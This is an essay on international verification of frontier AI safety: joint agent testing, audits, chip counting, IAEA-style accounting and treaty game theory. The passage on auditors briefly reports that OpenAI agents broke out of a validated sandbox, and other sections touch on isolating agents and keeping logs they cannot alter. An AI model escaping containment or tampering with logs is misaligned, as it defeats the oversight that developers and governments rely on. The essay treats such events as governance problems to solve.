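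Seah and colleagues were more interested in testing methods than in ranking models. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* reports that the participants found agents had trouble with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The Singapore institute also warns that automated and human scores may conflict because people judge a task and its context differently. Singapore and South Korea later ran their own joint test with more realistic tasks.

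For rival states, this evidence is encouraging but limited. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, with France and South Korea adding variations, so the exercise is more informative about agreeing on questions and scores than about whether separate laboratories would get the same result. The human checkers could also see what the judging models had decided, which may have made them agree with the models more often. The cybersecurity strand, led by the UK, came closer to independent replication. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

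Seah and colleagues identify the models only by letter, which makes it easier for developers and governments to cooperate. But a government checking a threshold has to know whose model crossed it. An American and a Chinese institute could begin by separately testing the same open-weight model, which neither would need permission to use. They could then explain any difference in their scores.

### Auditors, resident evaluators and foreign institutes

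A government that can't examine a rival's model may still be able to judge how the rival handles it. In Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that a process can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests and stopped work when the rules required it, without telling a foreign government how the model works. But a developer can follow the agreed process and still be wrong about whether its safeguards work. OpenAI had validated its sandbox before its agents broke out, so auditors should also run some tests themselves.

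| Method | What it can prove | What it reveals | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Whether the developer followed its rules up to the audit | Confidential records, to the auditor | Yes, if the company cooperates |
| Evaluators inside the company | How staff and models behave day to day | Almost everything, to the evaluators | Outsiders have made short visits; long-term access is largely untested |
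| Mutual recognition of institutes | That a foreign institute used the agreed method | Little beyond its certificate | No US-China arrangement exists |
| Site inspection | The number of chips and the physical security | Layout, capacity and suppliers | The techniques exist; an agreement to use them does not |
| Records of computing use | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | When a company trains and how busy it is | At declared sites, with cooperation |
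| Checks built into chips | Where a chip is or what kind of work it can do | Depends on the design | Not with hardware that both rivals trust |

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), argues for independent audits of developers' safety and security practices. An audit covers a limited period, whereas an evaluator who works inside the company can watch decisions as staff make them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* compares such evaluators to the Pentagon staff who work inside contractors' factories. The investigators from METR and Redwood had only six days at OpenAI, after the damage was done. An evaluator who was there in June could have objected when staff let the test continue. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions, so they should rotate and report to someone outside the company.

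AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies without waiting for futuristic technology. But Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the risk consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that no one could confidently verify with today's technology that China had stopped. Both could be right, because auditors can establish what a known company is doing, but to confirm a national halt they would also have to rule out a secret project elsewhere. Rules on testing and safeguards depend less on finding secret projects, since most of the duties fall on known companies.

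*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a study of who carries out inspections under arms control agreements, recommends that governments start by overseeing their own laboratories while they build the basis for international inspection. Each government would then have to trust the other's institute, as aviation regulators often accept one another's approval of an aircraft. That trust failed over the Boeing 737 MAX, which American officials had approved after leaving much of the checking to Boeing. After two crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. Governments that recognize one another's certificates should therefore have the right to see the evidence behind them and to suspend recognition.

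Checking one another's tests also requires capable institutes. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* puts the annual budget of the main American testing agency at $15 million, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, so the agency would have about $250,000 for each if it did nothing else. One run of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on Astra cost ARC Prize between $19,000 and $26,000. China has no specialised central body for AI safety, so Washington would have difficulty deciding whose certificate to accept. Many of China's best experts work at institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models.

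### Counting chips and computing time

Chips are easier to inspect than models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that favours strict limits on AI, considers in its *Summary* (2026) ways to track chips, check that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and certify evaluations. The low-technology version resembles nuclear arms inspections. According to 4o4-ai's *Summary* of the same work, international inspectors would visit data centres to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras.

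Counting chips shows what a data centre could do. Inspectors would then compare this with what its operator says it did. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. The time needed to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If the operator hid 5% of the chips' time among its ordinary work, the same training would take about 19 months. Ten such sites hiding 5% each could finish in 58 days if they could work together. Inspectors therefore need to add up the unexplained time across a whole country, even when the amount at each site would be harmless on its own.

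Belfield describes a cheaper check between visits. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to chips chosen at random, and a chip that does not answer in time may be busy with undeclared training. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. If 5% of the chips were in secret use, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them with a probability of:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The calculation holds only if the operator cannot predict the sample and the auditor's list includes every chip. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number and recording every change of owner, but smuggled chips or those made outside the scheme would still be missing from the list. The method also provides little information about small models that need less computing, or about whether a developer protects its weights.

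A suspicious gap should lead to an inspection, but past agreements show how easily that can fail. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year in the Soviet Union to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Moscow offered three. That summer the two governments settled for a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory, and did not ban underground tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats the dispute over inspections as a warning for AI.

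Even an agreed right to inspect may go unused. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish nuclear disarmament research centre, found that states have not called for formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspect. The centre proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This is sensible, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as unusual, because a popular new product can also cause a sudden rise in a data centre's activity.

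Hardware could prevent some violations instead of detecting them. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing the training of new frontier models for about ten years, with factories making only "inference-only" chips. One of the researchers, Wesley Holliday, explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that these chips would run existing models but would be impractical for training. He added that makers could restrict the chips to approved models. The proposal would not affect training chips already installed, so inspectors would still have to account for those.

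Rivals would also have to trust the chips. *If you can't trust then verify* points out that decades of arms control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both accepted, because each feared that the other's spies had altered it. The post therefore proposes that each side use its own chips and rely on physical inspection.

### What nuclear safeguards can teach

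The IAEA combines a state's own declarations with independent checks. A country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors then count and measure the material, compare the plant's records with the country's reports, and use seals and cameras to watch it between visits. They look for a difference in this balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

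Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 30 kg and has 109.5 kg left. Half a kilogram is unaccounted for. The gap may be a measurement error, but inspectors will want an explanation before it approaches 8 kg, the amount the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb.

The same formula works reasonably well for chips but fails for model weights. If a company with one copy of Heron sends a copy to a second data centre, its opening stock is one, it ships one, and its closing stock is still one. The balance would look the same if someone had also made a secret copy.

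Declarations also don't reveal what a state leaves out, as the IAEA learned with nuclear material. Its early inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), although outsiders discovered the secret programmes, or the states abandoned them, before they produced weapons. After inspectors found Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA introduced a protocol that required broader declarations and allowed short-notice visits and tests of dust for traces of nuclear work. Secret AI training leaves no such dust. Satellites or power companies may detect the electricity and cooling that a large data centre needs, but a smaller one running a stolen model could look like any other data centre.

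The IAEA is also a weaker precedent for the United States and China than its reputation suggests, because both are recognised nuclear powers and choose which civilian sites to open to its inspectors. New START is a closer precedent, since it let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces, but it expired in February 2026 (Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*). Negotiators can still borrow individual IAEA tools. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of them one by one, which is more useful than asking whether AI needs its own IAEA. Seals and cameras could be adapted to chips much more easily than dust sampling could.

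### Can a state check a rival's security without learning to defeat it?

Suppose country B wants to confirm that Heron's developer in country A lets no more than 1 GB of data a day leave its secure network. B needs a reliable meter on every outgoing line that shows only whether the total stayed under the limit. It does not need the building plans or the software. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), considers a similar approach in which computers run an agreed check on private data without exposing it.

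The inspected state would fear that a meter from the inspecting state was a spying device, and the inspecting state would fear that a meter from the inspected state gave false readings. The United States, Russia and the IAEA faced the same problem between 1996 and 2002. They developed equipment to examine parts of nuclear weapons and show only a pass or a fail, but never put it into use.

B could bring ten identical meters, and A could choose one at random to install and dismantle the other nine. If B had altered one meter, A would have a one in ten chance of installing it. If B had altered two or more, at least one would be among the nine that A dismantled, though A would still have to recognise the alteration. B could then seal the installed meter and check the seal later. The meter would not detect a disk carried out by an employee, so B would also want to know about searches and guards,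 and its inspectors would learn more about the building as a result.

Other safeguards become weaker when a rival examines them. B's spies could use a list of the staff with access to choose whom to approach, and the rules for triggering an alarm to avoid setting it off. Even a test result alone can help an attacker. If B learned that Heron's developer had just failed a break-in test, it would know that the weights were vulnerable. The developer should therefore learn of a failure first and have time to repair it before B is told, but until then B would be relying on a safeguard that did not work.

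An examiner from A, or from a neutral country, could inspect these details and give B a short certificate. That would probably be enough at SL3, where both governments want to keep criminals out. The certificate would be much less convincing at SL4 or SL5, where the suspected attackers include B and A would have the strongest reasons to limit what the examiner saw. At those levels, B could check a few measurable limits itself but would have to take much of the rest on trust.

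In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) advises against designing verification around the worst case. He proposes an exchange between verification experts, with technical work starting before political conditions are right. These experts could test the meters and seals in an empty data centre, where a failure would not expose anyone's model.

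## Would rival states accept common standards and keep them?

Verification experts can design meters and seals before a treaty exists, but their governments also have to want a treaty. The United States and China have accepted a few arrangements that require little of them, such as an incident channel. Both resist rules that could affect which of them leads in AI. Many other governments and some leading American developers want to go further, but they cannot make either country agree.

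### What each party wants

The US administration wants to keep the country's lead in AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Trump told the assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in". If AI brings great military and economic power, a limit that binds both countries equally hurts the leader more, because the follower can use the time to catch up. The administration does accept narrower cooperation. Bessent said the two countries needed to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", The Straits Times reported. A lead does not protect Americans from accidents with American models, but Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Trump has called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax".

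Beijing, by contrast, worries that a slowdown would keep China in second place. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing development worldwide but also wanted tighter controls on exports of advanced technology to China, which gave Beijing a reason to be suspicious. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called his plan a "Cold War playbook". In July, Xi said that AI should stay under human control but also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

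China opposes slowing AI development but still recognizes the dangers. Its cyberspace regulator updated the national safety framework in September and warned that AI was increasingly able to deceive. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia in Beijing, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. But some Chinese engineers think their models are still too far behind for catastrophe to be an immediate concern. China's security minister also counts threats to the political regime among AI's main risks, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). Negotiators would therefore have to keep political speech out of any shared definition of a serious incident.

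Smaller powers could suffer from an accident with a model they did not help build. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" for international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The Call for Control's proposed institution would give such countries a say in the standards. Some also want AI industries of their own. French President Emmanuel Macron wants countries to be able to audit models themselves, but he also wants every region to develop its own models and computing power.

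The developers asking for coordination say they cannot manage the danger alone. At the UN Security Council in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Common rules would let a careful company slow down without losing customers to a careless one. They could also benefit established companies, which can afford to comply more easily than newcomers.

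Some people want a halt to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. An October 2025 statement, signed by the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among many others, called for a ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Supporters of a halt argue that if nobody knows how to control such a system, better security and testing will not make it safe to build, and people may not get a second chance. A halt would delay or prevent whatever benefits superintelligence could bring, and it would require rival states to accept the limits they resist most.

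Sceptics of voluntary agreements point to past failures. "It hasn't worked before," Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News about promises that no regulator follows up. The record since the Seoul summit partly supports him, because governments never produced the thresholds they had planned. But many of the companies that made voluntary promises there published safety frameworks, which legislators could later build on.

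### What rivals can share cheaply

| Measure | What a state gives up | Effect on relative power |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Some privacy about failures | Small |
| Test methods | Some knowledge of what its testers look for | Small, if the most dangerous test questions stay secret |
| Basic security practice, up to about SL3 | Advice that is mostly public already | Small |
| Release bans | Sales and influence abroad | Large for a country whose companies rely on open weights |
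| Training limits | A possible military and economic advantage | Large |
| Inspection | Secrets about sites, chips and suppliers | Large, especially at military sites |

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risk was the "low-hanging fruit". The Straits Times reported that Kyle Chan of Brookings thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made such talks easier, but considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

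Even the easier measures have drawbacks. A realistic hacking test can also be used to train a model to hack, so governments might share scoring rules and sample tasks but keep the most dangerous tasks to themselves. A ban on releasing open weights could affect China more than the United States, because many Chinese developers publish their weights, while most leading American models are available only as hosted services. Beijing would therefore see such a ban as designed to favor its competitors.

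### Why a state might break its promise

Suppose countries A and B agree not to train models above a certain level until they have better safeguards. The invented numbers below are each country's gain or loss, with A's first. In the last column, each breach also causes expected accident damage of 3 to both countries.

| A | B | Without accidents | With accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agreement | Keeps it | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
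| Keeps the agreement | Breaks it | 0, 5 | −3, 2 |
| Breaks the agreement | Keeps it | 5, 0 | 2, −3 |
| Breaks the agreement | Breaks it | 1, 1 | −5, −5 |

Without accidents, A does better by cheating, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1, although both would get 3 if they complied.

Verification can change this. If inspectors detect a breach with probability d and the cheat then loses 4, perhaps because other countries stop selling it chips, the value of cheating on a country that complies is:

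5 − 4d

Cheating is worth less than complying once d exceeds 50%. A should then comply even if it expects B to cheat, because cheating would be worth 1 − 4d, which is less than −1, while complying would be worth 0.

The more a state values winning, the more tempting it is to cheat. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers see AI as a "winner-takes-all race". If winning were worth 9 instead of 5, cheating would be worth 9 − 4 = 5 even if inspectors caught every breach. The penalty may also be smaller than 4. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Some researchers have proposed letting signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure so they could directly stop a state that cheats, but Finke does not assume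 such a system will exist.

A shared fear of accidents leads both countries to comply out of self-interest, even without inspectors. In the last column, if B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 2 by cheating. If B cheats, A loses 3 by complying and 5 by also cheating. In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chinese experts similarly argue that winning the AI race would not remove the shared risks.

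But each government acts on its own estimate of the danger. If A thought a breach would cause damage of only 1, it would expect a payoff of 4 from cheating on a country that complied, and would cheat. B, if it believed the danger was greater, would still comply, and A would take advantage. Joint research into accidents could therefore help an agreement as much as inspection does, if it persuaded both governments that the danger was real.

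Governments are much less tempted to break a promise to send warnings. A government that hides an incident avoids some embarrassment but gains little power, and it risks having its rival mistake an accident for an attack.

### From Geneva to an agreement on nuclear command

The Geneva talks in May 2024 failed roughly as the table predicts. The Chinese delegation doubted the danger and suspected American motives, so it saw little benefit in limits.

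Six months later, in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called this "a breaking of the seal". The agreement was easy to accept because neither side wanted a machine to start a nuclear war and neither had to give up a weapon. It did not provide for inspections, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed anything. A state could keep the agreement and still let AI analyse the radar warnings that its president relies on to make that decision.

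The two cases show that suspicion does not prevent every agreement, but they are too few to show how rivals would treat one that required sacrifices. The Los Angeles Times warned that Beijing might claim to lag behind the United States to win concessions, and pointed to earlier deals on trade and cybersecurity that Washington now thinks disadvantaged American companies. In 2015, for example, Presidents Xi and Obama promised not to support hacking for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

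### When the United States told the Soviet Union about nuclear locks

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in NATO countries in June 1962. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Pentagon general counsel John McNaughton described the idea in a public speech, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

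Sharing the idea of nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union helped both countries, because a lock made an unauthorised Soviet launch less likely without making the weapon more destructive. The United States also kept its lock designs secret. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration reportedly refused because the details could reveal too much about American weapons. Pakistan accepted other American help with nuclear security after 2001, but reportedly feared that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable its weapons.

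AI developers could similarly explain how they separate test computers from the internet, store logs where agents cannot change them, and halt a run automatically. Each country could then build its own version, which would avoid Pakistan's worry. The comparison with nuclear locks works less well for research into making models follow instructions, because a lock does not increase a bomb's power, but a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to an army. Governments would therefore have reason to share isolation methods sooner than training methods.

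### Who should write the rules?

| Forum | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Includes most leading developers and computing power | A dispute over trade or chips could stop it | Incident warnings |
| A coalition without them | Can start now, with large markets and capable testing institutes | Cannot control what American or Chinese developers do internally | Test methods and rules for access to its markets |
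| A universal body | Gives every country that could be harmed a say | Slow, and the strongest states may ignore it | Common definitions and help for countries without institutes |

A core agreement between the United States and China would cover the most dangerous models with the fewest signatures, but their relationship is unstable. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in November, Washington tightened its controls on AI chips and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal would test the détente. The incident channel would therefore be more useful if technical staff kept it open during trade disputes.

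A coalition that includes no superpower can still reach some American developers directly, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration even though their government did not. It would have more trouble reaching Chinese developers, none of which signed.

Universal standards face resistance from both the United States and China. Trump rejects global control of AI. China supports a role for the UN and has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization since 2025, but it opposes rules that would preserve the American lead. A body that began by defining incidents and training national testers would require less of either country than one that could forbid a model's release.

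States could also use the forums in sequence. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which other countries then amended and joined. This precedent shows that two rivals can write rules for the world, and also why others may object. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the rest promised not to acquire any. Smaller states would have a better chance of avoiding such a bargain on AI if they agreed on their own tests and demands before the two powers produced a draft.

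### How aviation and banking rules reach reluctant states

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards but cannot ground an airline. Countries enforce the standards by deciding which airlines may land. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether foreign regulators meet those standards. When the FAA downgraded Mexico's regulator in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the higher rating in 2023.

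The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental group that includes the United States and China, sets standards against money laundering. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but it publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses, and banks then look more closely at business with them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the task force's "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

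A coalition could use its markets in the same way by letting hospitals, banks and public offices buy only from developers that meet the common standard. A Chinese developer that wanted those customers might comply even if Beijing had signed nothing. Belfield would instead use access to chips, letting only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced ones. Suppliers could enforce this because many steps in making the chips involve just one to three companies worldwide.

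These incentives would work best on middle-sized countries that want foreign customers or data centres. The United States controls much of the chip supply and already denies China the best chips, so a threat to withhold them would have little effect on either country. An offer to restore China's access might persuade Beijing, but the US administration would see that as giving up its lead. The finance group showed a similar limit with Russia, which it suspended in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist when Ukraine asked it to.

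Restricting market access also would not control a model that a developer keeps for its own use, and it could hurt those who have done nothing wrong. Some banks responded to money-laundering rules by dropping honest customers in poor countries because checking them cost too much. An AI standard could likewise shut out a country that has no testing institute. The Call for Control asked that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, according to Asianet Newsable. A coalition would have to pay for some of that expertise and evaluation before it closed its markets.

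### How an agreement could change or end

Governments may sign more readily if they know how they can leave. Finke examined eight agreements on arms and the environment and found that none specified which achievements would end it. They mostly set out what happens if an unhappy party wants to withdraw. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, which many parties still do not recognise. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships, lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan gave the required two years' notice.

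Finke considers a five-year agreement between the NATO countries and China to limit the computation used for training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the limit for two years or end it.

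It is hard to choose conditions that show whether AI has become safer. Several years without accidents would be easy to observe but might only show that the limit was working, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts could consider more evidence, but governments might refuse to let it overrule them. Finke therefore leaves the final decision to the parties. This protects their sovereignty but lets one country block an agreement on conditions unless the text allows a smaller group to decide.

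Under Finke's proposal, a country could withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it, for example if a state outside the agreement was catching up. Finke chose this period because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months. The period is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Short notice makes joining less risky but gives the remaining parties little time to respond if a major power leaves. Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

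Rules on security, warnings and release might not need to expire. A limit on computation is only a rough way to limit danger, so governments would have to raise it as safeguards improved, but a threshold based on what a model can do could stay in place while the tests used to measure it changed. Finke accepts this in principle but notes that nobody has yet defined capability levels that developers could not game.

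The tests would need to change much faster than a treaty normally can, since Anthropic revised one of its own thresholds twice in about three months. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, parties that cannot reach consensus can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds every party without a new ratification. An AI agreement could let technical experts update tests this way but require unanimity for new duties, such as inspections. It could also keep the duty to warn in force for some years after a country leaves, because that country's AI agents could still enter other countries' computers.
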